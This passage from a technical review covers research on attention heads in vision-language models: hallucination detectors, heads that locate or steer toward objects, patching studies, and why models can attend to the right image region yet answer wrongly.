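Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, ran several detectors, including the summed score of Jiang and colleagues, on the same data splits. They kept all the objects from one image in the same split so that no detector could be trained on one part of a caption and tested on another. The AUROC of the summed score varied widely.

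| Model | COCO captions | POPE | Pascal VOC questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.9 | 70.2 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.2 | 70.1 | 67.0 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 82.5 | 62.5 | 72.2 |

The summed score still works on captions from newer models, but these tests did not control for position or repetition. Its 80.9% on LLaVA captions is about what HaloProbe achieved with position and repetition alone. The summed score usually does worse on yes/no questions, where every answer comes at the same point in the reply.

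Wen and colleagues based their own detector on how attention moves across the image from one layer to the next. They average the attention weights across the heads in each layer, rescale the weights on the image tokens to sum to 1, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between each pair of neighboring layers. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention shifted more for false objects than for true ones, mainly in layers 8 to 16.

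On LLaVA captions, these shifts alone gave an AUROC of 85.7%. The rescaling removes the total amount of image attention, which the original argument relies on. So in this test, where in the image the model attended, and how steadily, was more informative than its total attention to the image.

### Keeping the heads separate

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the per-head approach more broadly in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*. For each head, they measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the words already generated. They then calculated how far these shares differed from the head's average on true words, and used the differences from all heads as inputs to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

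The detector reached an AUROC of 92.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions and 97.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B's. Wang and colleagues reran the rival detectors on the same splits, and VIB-Probe, which uses the heads' full output vectors, scored 91.0% on LLaVA. On a set of captions in which experts had marked false passages, Wang and colleagues' detector dropped to 85.2% on LLaVA, so the high figures partly depend on COCO and its automatic labels.

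Treating the heads separately improved detection the most. On LLaVA captions, it raised the AUROC from 82.7%, with raw attention shares averaged within each layer, to 92.6%, with a separate entry for each head. Subtracting each head's usual behavior added almost nothing. On POPE, separating the heads raised the AUROC by only about two points, from 95.0% to 97.1%.

The image share was useful, but other shares were nearly as informative. Averaged over six models, a caption detector scored 93.2% using only each head's attention to the image, 91.7% using only attention to the user's text, and 91.2% using only attention to the generated words. These inputs overlap because the four shares sum to 1.

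Lower image attention was not a consistent sign of a false object. Wang and colleagues found that some heads attended less to the image at false objects while others attended more, and that the overall direction reversed between COCO captions and POPE. They also grouped LLaVA's false objects by attention pattern. Compared with true objects at similar positions, one group showed reduced image attention, another showed unusually high image attention, and in a third the model attended heavily to the text already written. The original argument fits the first group well but does not fit the second.

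To address the objection about position, they also paired each false object with the nearest true object in the same caption and compared the heads on the two. The differences they found in one half of the captions showed the same pattern in the other half, so the pattern was not simply a result of words coming late in the caption. But they did not match the pairs by repetition, so some of the pattern could reflect the difference between first and later mentions of an object.

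Scores from separate papers are hard to compare even when the model and benchmark are the same. DHCP, a detector that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses the attention to each image patch. On LLaVA captions, it scored 82.0% in tests by Wang and colleagues and 81.8% in tests by Wen and colleagues. On POPE, it scored 93.8% in Wang's tests and 60.7% in Wen's. Wang and colleagues fed the model both "Yes" and "No" as answers to each question and kept the heads separate, whereas Wen and colleagues averaged the heads. These differences may explain much of the gap on POPE.

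Detectors also lose accuracy on data they were not trained on. The detector of Wen and colleagues scored 94.9% on Pascal VOC questions after training on them, but 86.7% after training on POPE. Its score on POPE fell from 81.4% to 74.8% when it was trained on Pascal VOC instead. Both are yes/no tasks. Moving from questions to captions would be a harder test, because Wang and colleagues found that the direction of the image signal reversed between the two.

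### Detection without a cause

A detector can work even if the attention pattern does not influence the answer. Half of HaloProbe's attention inputs come from the step after the model has chosen the object word, so they cannot have caused that choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they detect could cause the false object, result from it, or be part of an attempted self-correction.

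Wen and colleagues came closer to testing whether the model uses what it attends to. They grayed out the 30% of the image that received the most attention and measured the probability of the same word again. If the word depended on that region, its probability should drop. A detector using only the word's probabilities before and after masking, and their difference, reached 72.8% on LLaVA captions, 66.1% on Qwen2.5-VL and 57.8% on InternVL-2.5, which is not far above chance. The weak result does not prove that the models ignored the covered regions, because a model can often guess a hidden object from the rest of the scene, and averaging attention over all heads may have selected the wrong patches.

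## Heads that attend to the object named in the text

Averaging LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention over all its heads gives a noisy map of the image that rarely shows where the named object is. Some individual heads give a much clearer map. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a few of these heads consistently attend to the named object across images, and called them localization heads.

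A localization head attends to the image region showing the object that the text names. If the prompt asked about a ball instead of a dog, the head's attention would move from the dog to the ball. High image attention alone is not enough, because a head could put 90% of its attention on the image and direct all of it to an attention sink in the sky, or spread it evenly over all 576 patches, whichever object the prompt named.

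### Choosing the heads

Kang and colleagues used RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each pick out one object, such as "third from right". They read each head's attention from the last token of the text, because that token can gather information from the whole phrase. They skipped the model's first two layers and ranked the remaining heads on 1,000 random pairs of image and phrase:

1. Add up each head's attention to all image tokens and drop the heads below a threshold. Most heads attend little to the image, so the curve of sorted values bends sharply, and the threshold sits at the bend. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it is 0.24.
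2. For each pair, measure how concentrated each remaining head's attention is in space, and select the ten most concentrated heads.
3. Count how often each head makes the top ten over the 1,000 pairs, and rank the heads by this count.

The measure of concentration is spatial entropy. To compute it, they mark every patch whose weight is above the map's average and group marked patches that touch, even at a corner, into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_N$. The entropy is then

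$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(C_i)\log P(C_i),\qquad P(C_i)=\frac{|C_i|}{\sum_j |C_j|},$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of patches in a cluster. Suppose that a map has six marked patches. If they form one cluster, the entropy is 0. If they form a cluster of four and a cluster of two, it is 0.64 (with natural logarithms), and if all six are isolated, it is 1.79.

None of these three steps uses the object's true position, so a head that always attended to the same compact spot of sky would pass them all. To check separately whether the chosen heads follow the text, Kang and colleagues compared the heads' maps with the true outlines of the objects. The maps of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the named object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top two heads were both in layer 14.

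### Drawing a box from three heads

To locate an object, Kang and colleagues take the maps of the three top-ranked heads, blur them slightly to remove noise, and add them. They then draw a box around the patches with high values in the combined map. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on the validation sets of RefCOCO and two related collections.

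| Method | Trained to locate objects | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | no | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Shikra-7B | yes | 87.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Ferret-7B | yes | 87.5 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | no | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Ferret-13B | yes | 89.5 | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| CogVLM-17B | yes | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| GroundVLP | no | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |

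Three heads of an unmodified model come within two points of models of the same size fine-tuned to write boxes, except for Ferret-13B on RefCOCO. They do far better than GroundVLP, the best earlier method without training, but clearly worse than the larger CogVLM. The phrases used to rank the heads come from RefCOCO's training set, so the method isn't entirely independent of the benchmark, but the ranking needs no labeled boxes.

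The ablations show that high image attention is not enough to identify these heads. When Kang and colleagues chose three heads by both total image attention and spatial concentration, LLaVA-1.5-13B got 87.2% of the boxes right. Choosing them by total image attention alone gave 23.9%, and by spatial concentration alone, 31.3%. Choosing new heads for each picture, rather than using the same three throughout, gave 67.4%, because a head's attention can cluster around the wrong thing in any single picture. Adding heads helps only up to a point. On a related task, in which the model must outline the object, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three and 65.4 with five.

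These results show that a program can read the object's position from the model's attention. Kang and colleagues did not switch the heads off or redirect them, so the results don't show whether the model uses that position.

### A general score

If the object's position is known, researchers can measure directly how much attention each head sends there. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, put the score that several groups use into a common form, which amounts to

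$$M_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,R_n}\;\frac{1}{|S_n|}\sum_{s\,\in\,S_n}a_h(s\to t;\,n).$$

Here $a_h(s\to t;\,n)$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from token $s$ to token $t$ on example $n$, and $N$ is the number of examples. $R_n$ is the set of image tokens that cover the target object. $S_n$ is the attention source, the set of positions whose attention the researchers measure. The score sums the attention from each source position to the target, then averages over the source positions and then over all examples.

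In an invented example, an image has four patches, two of which show a cat, and the prompt is "Find the cat." The attention source is the word "cat" and the final period.

| Head | Source token | Cat, patch 1 | Cat, patch 2 | Wall | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "cat" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A | period | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | "cat" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | period | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

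The rest of each row's attention goes to text. With a single example, the scores are

$$M_A=\frac{0.55+0.15}{2}=0.35,\qquad M_B=\frac{0.20+0.25}{2}=0.225.$$

Head A scores higher than head B, although B has far more image attention (0.80 on average, compared with 0.45). But if the researchers read attention only from the period, B scores higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.15 for A. The definition of these heads must therefore specify which tokens the attention is read from.

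The example also shows a weakness of the score. The cat fills half of the image but gets only 28% of head B's image attention, less than its share of the area. B still scores fairly high because it attends so much to the image as a whole. Such misleading scores are more likely when the target is large, since even attention spread at random will often land on it.

### Visual heads

Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, searched nine variants of LLaVA for what they call visual heads. They asked counting questions whose answer is a single digit and measured attention from that digit. Their score multiplies a head's image attention by $1+C\,f(\ell)$. The concentration $C$ runs from 0 for evenly spread attention to 1 for attention on a single token, and $f(\ell)$ shrinks from the early layers to the late ones. A head can score high by attending sharply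 to any part of the image, so a visual head need not be a localization head.

Bi and colleagues then removed heads from two 7-billion-parameter models. Removing the 20 top-scoring heads in the first third of the layers lowered accuracy on POPE by 28 to 30 points, while removing 20 random heads from those layers lowered it by 2 to 4. Accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points when they removed the top 20 in the middle third, and by 1 to 7 when they removed the top 20 in the last third.

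Removing more heads casts doubt on this apparently strong evidence that the models see through their early visual heads. Without the top 50 early heads, accuracy on POPE fell to 10% in one model and 16% in the other. A model that answered yes or no without seeing the image would get about half of the questions right. The models had probably stopped giving usable answers, so at least part of the damage was to language processing in general. Removing 100 lower-scoring heads from the same layers did about as much harm.

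### Visual retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) scored heads by their attention to the image region containing the named object. They gave the model a phrase from RefCOCO and had it write the coordinates of a box around the object. They tried eight versions of the score and judged each by how many boxes the model got wrong after they masked, or disabled, the 20 top-scoring heads. It made little difference whether they summed the attention over the object or only checked if the most attended token lay on it. The source of the attention mattered much more. Masking caused more wrong boxes when they scored heads by attention from the coordinates the model was writing than by attention from the prompt, so they used the coordinates and called the top-scoring heads visual retrieval heads.

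In tests of eleven models, masking these 20 heads lowered the share of correct boxes by up to 80 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share fell to about 7%, compared with 86% when Park and colleagues masked 20 random heads. The model still wrote well-formed boxes but put them in the wrong place, which suggests that the masking did not cause general damage to its language.

The 20 masked heads are 1.7% of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and up to 2.6% of the heads in models that have fewer. These percentages depend on the choice to mask 20, so the scores are a better measure of how rare such heads are. Depending on the model, between 0 and 4% of the heads scored above 0.005, which means that more than 0.5% of their attention from the output went to the object. Heads that matter a great deal for locating objects can therefore have only a small share of their attention on those objects.

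Masking Kang and colleagues' localization heads did less damage than masking the visual retrieval heads. But the comparison favors the visual retrieval heads, because Park and colleagues had chosen their scoring method by how much masking the heads it picked hurt performance on this same task. Kang and colleagues chose heads whose attention maps were easy to read, and they used the prompt rather than the output to find them.

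The results on other tasks are more convincing. Park and colleagues masked the heads they had found with boxes while four models answered questions about colors, spatial relations, counts and mathematical figures. Accuracy fell by 9 to 41 points across the seven benchmarks, while masking random heads never lowered it by more than 5. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 36.9% on a test of spatial reasoning and from 88.4% to 74.5% on counting. So these heads do more than help the model write coordinates. Park and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights mainly show where the information comes from, not what the heads read there.

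### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads that follow the part of the image the model is describing. They used comic strips with six panels side by side, so that the correct place to look was never in doubt. For each strip they asked Qwen3-VL-8B six times what was happening, once for each panel, and measured the attention from the last token of the prompt. A head's gaze score is

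$$\text{GazeScore}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k},$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is its attention to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. This is the general discovery score with the panel as the target and the last prompt token as the source.

Gandikota and Bau kept the raw weights instead of dividing by total image attention, because otherwise a head that puts almost no attention on the image could get a perfect score. But with raw weights, a head can score well without tracking anything. A head that spreads 90% of its attention evenly over the six panels scores 0.15, while a head that puts 10% of its attention on the image, all of it on the correct panel, scores only 0.10.

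As a group, the 100 top-scoring heads track the panel the model is describing. When the model told the story freely, their attention stayed on the first panel during its description and moved to the second within a few tokens of the text doing so. When the model was asked to tell the story backward, their attention moved from the last panel to the first.

Gandikota and Bau then forced the 100 heads to put all their image attention on one chosen panel and asked about the main event in the comic. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. The answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Redirecting random heads gave 14.6%, and redirecting every head in the model gave 0.9% because the output turned to nonsense. Localization heads also steered the answer, but less well than gaze heads. Kadir and Sonntag point out that this study and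 the one on visual retrieval heads each used only one random set of heads as a control.

The heads found with comics also worked on photographs. When Gandikota and Bau directed them to an object in a COCO image and asked what was there, the model named the object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they directed other heads. Both experiments measure steerability, or how far the answer follows where the heads are made to attend. Gandikota and Bau did not test whether the heads are necessary, which masking them would measure.

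The method failed in the models used in much of the research on hallucination. Steering reached at most 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Yet in LLaVA-1.5-13B, three localization heads found 87.2% of the objects in RefCOCO. If both results hold, the model's heads attend to the right object, but moving their attention has only a limited effect on what the model writes.

Other explanations are possible. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads develop only if the image encoder is trained together with the language model, which was not done for LLaVA-1.5. The task may also be harder for this model than locating an object in a photograph. LLaVA-1.5 normally pads an image to a square and shrinks it to 336 pixels. In a strip of six square panels, each panel would be only 56 pixels wide and cover 16 image tokens.

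Gaze heads also seem to be only some of the heads that models use to describe an image. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies how models move from one region to the next and finds the heads for each step by other means. Of the 32 heads that read the next region, 23 are among the top 100 gaze heads. But the top 100 include only 4 of the 16 heads that relay information and none of the 16 that determine the language of the answer. A head can matter to a description without attending to the region described, and a score based on attention to a target will not reliably find such a head.

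### Measuring contribution instead of attention

Another approach is to measure how much each head contributes to the answer, regardless of where it attends. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph with one word. They first cut off one head at a time from the image by replacing the image keys and values it reads with averages. This had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80% of the images, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the correct word's score.

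The likely reason is that other heads made up for the missing one. Kim and colleagues therefore cut off many different groups of heads and fitted a linear regression to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b.$$

Each entry of $x$ is 1 if a head can read the image and 0 if it cannot, and $\hat{\pi}(x)$ is the predicted score of the correct word, scaled so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with every head cut off from the image gets 0. The method, called head attribution, uses each head's coefficient $\theta$ as the estimate of its contribution.

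To see the advantage, suppose that the score is 1 with two heads, 0.9 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Cutting off one head lowers the score by only 0.1, so each looks unimportant. A regression on all four combinations gives each head a coefficient of 0.5, because it averages the loss of 0.1 when the other head is present with the loss of 0.9 when it is absent.

On real models, the regression explained at least 77% of the variation in the score on average. When Kim and colleagues switched heads back on in order of their coefficients, they needed fewer heads to recover 80% of the score than when they ranked heads by image attention or by the effect of removing them one at a time. They had to remove many more heads than that to lower the score to 20%, which again suggests that the models have spare heads.

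The heads' contributions did not correlate significantly with their attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, many heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. This seems to contradict Bi and colleagues, who found that removing early heads hurt most, but their experiment also removed whatever the heads read from the text. Kim and colleagues blocked only what the heads read from the image.

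The finding is evidence against choosing heads by their total attention to the image, as is done for visual heads. It is less of a problem for localization heads, because Kim and colleagues did not compare contribution with attention to the object itself. Across individual image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that attention and contribution did correlate, at 0.70. The location of attention within the image is thus more informative than its total amount. The correlation was still loose, since many highly attended tokens contributed nothing and some background tokens mattered.

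Kim and colleagues also found that almost all of the image information went directly to the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's turn. When only those tokens could attend to the image, the model kept 97.7% of the score that its most important heads provided. The words of the question received almost nothing, perhaps because "What is the main object in the image?" names no object to look for. An attention score measured from those words would not have detected this transfer.

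### Naming an object and locating it

Head attribution covers only naming. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, compared naming with locating in two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL-3.5. They took 50 photographs and used an image editor to paint over one object in each. Then they applied activation patching to one head at a time, copying its output at the prompt tokens from the original photograph to the edited one. For naming, they asked whether the object was present, and for locating, they asked for its box. They scored each head by its mediation fraction:

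$$\text{MF}=\frac{P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{src}}}.$$

The three terms are the model's perplexity on the correct answer for the edited photograph, the edited photograph with the copied head, and the original photograph. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts that answer. If it is 10 without the object, 2 with it, and 6 after copying one head, that head closes half of the gap, so its fraction is 0.5.

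Most heads had a fraction near zero. The few that mattered were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA-1.5 and 16 to 22 in InternVL-3.5. Single heads had clear effects here but not in the first experiment by Kim and colleagues. The two results are compatible because, on the edited photograph, no other head carries information about the object that could mask the tested head's effect. The top two localization heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B are in layer 14, which is within the range for LLaVA-1.5, but that doesn't show they are among the heads that mattered.

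Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that naming and locating rely on largely distinct heads, but "partly shared" describes their data better. The two tasks shared two of their top ten heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among the top 50, they shared between 15 and 20, depending on the model. That is less than half, but two random sets of 50 would share only about two. The rankings also come from only 50 photographs, and noise in the rankings would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

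Schaumlöffel and colleagues also removed heads step by step and measured how well the models could still locate objects. Removing the naming heads hurt locating badly, even though many of them had not ranked high for locating. They infer that the model first identifies an object and then works out where it ends. This order is plausible, but their control heads had mediation fractions near zero, and many of them are outside the middle layers where the naming heads cluster. Removing any large group of heads from those layers might have hurt locating too.

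## Attending to the right place and still answering wrongly

Vision-language models often attend to the part of an image that contains the answer and still get the answer wrong. Several teams have found this by comparing where models attend when they answer correctly and when they answer incorrectly. The cause is less certain, because a model can lose the information at any of several points between the image and the answer.

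### Attention on wrong answers

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, with boxes around the words that contain the answers. They measured attention from the position where the answer begins, averaged over the heads in each layer. They then calculated each patch's relative attention by dividing its attention under the question by its attention when they asked the model for a general description of the image. For example, a patch that receives 2% of the attention under the question and 1% under the general request has a relative attention of 2. An attention sink that receives 10% both times has a relative attention of 1.

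Zhang and colleagues define the attention ratio as the sum of relative attention inside the answer's box, divided by the average sum for boxes of the same size across the image. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. But a ratio above 1 only means that the right box drew more attention than an average box. The ratio is also an average over thousands of questions, so the models may have attended elsewhere on many of the ones they got wrong.

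*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on VisualCOT, a dataset in which people marked the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers, tokens inside the marked region drew more attention than the other image tokens, even when the answer was wrong. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested a model whose training strengthens its attention to the relevant region. The attention curves for right and wrong answers nearly coincided, and the curve for wrong answers was sometimes higher.

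*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common such cases are. In about 15 of 100 wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial version of POPE, attention formed one tight cluster on the relevant object. In one type of case, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" The share would probably be higher among questions about objects that are present, because when the model wrongly says "yes" about an absent object, there is no right place to attend to. Attention was also scattered in about 22% of the correct answers, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy.

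### The layers that find the object

In *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) measured how well each layer's attention matches an object's position. For each object that a model correctly named in its descriptions of 500 COCO images, they compared the attention from that word with the object's bounding box. The overlap was low in the early layers, highest in the middle ones and lower again in the late ones. Attention was also most concentrated in the middle layers.

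Liu and colleagues credit "deep" layers instead, but their examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B are layers 16 to 26 of 32, which start in the middle of the network. In the same model, Kang and colleagues found the top two localization heads in layer 14, the layer Zhang and colleagues chose for locating the answer. The studies therefore disagree less about layers than their labels suggest.

Shukla and Kira interpret the late decline as a shift toward language processing. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost information about the object. Layers only add to the vector at the current position, so information that the middle layers copy from the image stays there unless later layers counteract it. A model that has already read what it needs from the image would show the same decline as one that has come to rely on its language prior.

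### A region too small to encode in detail

Suppose someone recolors a strawberry blue in a photograph and asks a model what color the strawberry is in the picture. The model attends to the strawberry but answers "red". One possible reason is that the strawberry is too small for the image encoder to capture its color.

There is strong evidence that the size of the answer's region in the image affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues divided the TextVQA questions by the area of the answer's box: under 0.5% of the image, from 0.5% to 5%, and at least 5%. A box in the smallest group covers less area than 3 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image patches. They cut out the smallest square around each box, enlarged it and gave it to the model along with the original image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

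| Model | Input | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | original image | 39.4 | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | with crop | 70.0 | 65.4 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | original image | 56.4 | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen-VL | with crop | 70.4 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | original image | 65.8 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | with crop | 75.6 | 81.3 | 71.7 |

Cropping helps most when the text is small, as this explanation predicts. But a crop around the right box also indicates which words to read. With crops, LLaVA-1.5 did better on small text than on large text, which added detail alone would not explain. A tight crop around a few small words removes almost everything else in the picture.

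Zhang and colleagues also used the model's own attention to choose the crop, without using the correct box. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8% to 55.2%. Cropping around the correct boxes had raised it by about 17 points over the three groups combined, so the attention-based crops achieved a little under half of that gain. On V\*, a test with small details in very large images, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3%. Most of that gain depended on splitting each image into blocks and computing attention for each block separately. Without this step, accuracy was 47.6%, probably because shrinking the whole image had erased the details before the model could attend to them.

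Highlighting the region helps too, although it adds no detail. Liu and colleagues selected the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked evidence on a small sample. For each new question, they used those layers' attention to darken the rest of the image, down to half its brightness. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 points on average across eight models.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, 11.1 points, but the attention maps for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models came from Qwen2.5-VL. The gains in those models show that highlighting helps, but not that the models had attended to the right place themselves. The four Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, which used attention from their own families, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. The size of the highlighted region cannot easily explain these gains, unless darkening the surroundings makes the encoder represent that region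 more precisely.

### Attention that lands on a sink

Attention can also seem to be on the strawberry because a sink happens to lie there. Sinks appear even in images with no content. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) gave a model a black image and traced each token's influence through the layers. Fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the total influence.

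A sink that overlaps the answer's box by chance can explain a single misleading map, but it explains the average results poorly, because the sinks would have to follow the box from image to image. The relative attention of Zhang and colleagues also removes much of the attention that a patch draws regardless of the question.

Sinks could instead cause errors by taking attention away from the object. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) suggests that what they add to a head's output often does little harm. In the model families that use full attention, sinks received between 29% and 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of a head's output. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. In another case, however, sinks supplied most of the output.

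*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) linked errors more directly to image tokens whose keys hardly depend on what the image shows. These tokens are common in the early layers and again in the late ones. Blocking them in the late layers improved scores on POPE and on MME, another perception benchmark, so some of the attention that late layers give to the image probably lowers accuracy.

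### Attention that copies little about the object

A head can attend to the strawberry and still copy almost nothing about its color. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), a token can receive a high attention weight even if its value vector is small or does not point in the direction of the output. Like "sitting" in the bench example, the word "strawberry" in the question could therefore push the answer toward "red" more strongly than the heavily attended blue patches push it toward "blue".

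Conversely, *Focus Matters* (2026) found that the quarter of image tokens that received the least attention influenced the output more than their share of attention would suggest, though they did not dominate it. Kim and colleagues found that a head's total image attention does not predict its contribution to the answer. These results make the explanation plausible, but they do not compare right and wrong answers.

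Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, but for whole attention modules and multi-layer perceptrons rather than single heads. They asked five models about absent objects, added noise to the image tokens, and restored one component at a time to its state without the noise. One group of components pushed toward the correct "no" when the intact model had answered correctly, but on average pushed toward "yes" when the intact model had wrongly said "yes".

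Some of this reversal comes from how the researchers sorted the data, because restoring components that carry image content tends to bring back the intact model's answer, right or wrong. The result still suggests that the image contributed to the false "yes", perhaps because a set table makes a fork seem likely. The information a model copies from an image can therefore be misleading as well as insufficient.

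### Knowledge that overrides the image

The model may also register that the strawberry is blue but still answer with the color strawberries usually have. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in five models, using 467 photographs of recolored objects. They asked the models what color each object was "here" and what color it was "usually".

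The models answered at least 86% of the "here" questions correctly. On the "usually" questions, accuracy fell from over 91% with ordinary photographs to between 18% and 56% with recolored ones, because the models often reported the color in the picture. This error is the opposite of the one in the strawberry example.

To find the heads involved, Lietzow and colleagues kept only the photographs for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model. They then used activation patching at the last position of the prompt, copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run and vice versa. Like Schaumlöffel and colleagues, they scored each head by how much of the gap between the two runs the copy closed. They measured the gap using the logit for the usual color minus the logit for the color shown.

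Each head got two such scores, one for each direction. Lietzow and colleagues found the main axis along which the heads' scores varied and selected the heads more than two standard deviations from the center. This selected 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads, but the cutoff largely determines that figure, since about 4.6% of any normally distributed quantity lies that far out. The selected heads include both "promoting" heads, which move the answer toward that of the run they come from, and "suppressing" heads, which move it away. The main result concerns the promoting heads, which make up 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads.

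Ablating all the promoting heads at the last position changed between 68% and 96% of the "usually" answers to the color in the picture. It changed only between 0.8% and 7.5% of the "here" answers, which suggests that ablation did not damage the model in general, although the study did not ablate random heads as a control. The heads were also not specific to color. On a small second set of odd images, such as a snowplow clearing sand, the same procedure found most of the same heads, and ablation had a similar but weaker effect.

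It is less certain that these heads carry remembered knowledge. The two runs differ only in the question, so a head that relayed the word "usually" could pass the same tests, because removing it would make the model fall back on the color it sees. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from how the models process the two prompts. The results were less clear when they searched for heads by changing the photograph instead of the question. Ablating the promoting heads found this way changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the "here" answers, and in both PaliGemma models it changed more of the "usually" answers than of the "here" answers.

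The selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT put 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image for the "here" question than for the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, they put 50% to 90% of their attention on the image for both questions. A head can therefore attend to the image just as much when the answer comes from memory as when it comes from the image.

The study shows that a few heads, mostly in the second half of the network, can switch an answer from what the image shows to what the model learned in training. It does not show that these heads cause mistaken answers, because Lietzow and colleagues excluded the cases in which a model says "red" when asked about the blue strawberry in the picture.

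Other studies do find errors in that direction. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that models had clearly captured the visual information even when their answers followed a language bias. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models kept giving the same answer to classic optical illusions after an edit changed what the picture showed. The training data may contain a standard answer for familiar illusions, which would make memory harder to override than for a recolored strawberry.

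*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested whether the heads that settle such conflicts are the model's general vision heads. Suppressing these heads' attention to the image did not lower accuracy on POPE, which suggests that they are not. But POPE may not be sensitive enough to test this, because LLaVA-1.5 lost only one or two points when Qian and colleagues blocked all attention from the output to the image.

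### A false premise in the question

The misleading information can also come from the question. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, asked five models questions that assumed something false about the image, such as a dog where the picture shows a cat. They paired each one with a neutral question about the same image. The model's preference for the false answer $y_h$ over the true answer $y_f$ is

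$$L(x)=\log p(y_h\mid x)-\log p(y_f\mid x).$$

They call their method path patching, but it amounts to activation patching of one head at a time. They copied a head's output from the neutral run into the run with the false premise and averaged the change over 256 examples:

$$I_h=\text{average of }\bigl[L(x_{\text{false}})-L(x_{\text{false}}\text{ with head } h \text{ from the neutral run})\bigr].$$

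If the preference for "dog" is 1.5 and falls to 1.1 after the copy, the head's score is +0.4, which means the head was driving the model toward the false answer. If the preference rises to 1.8, the score is −0.3, which means the head was pushing it away from that answer. MACI, a method based on these signed scores, suppresses driving heads when it detects a conflict.

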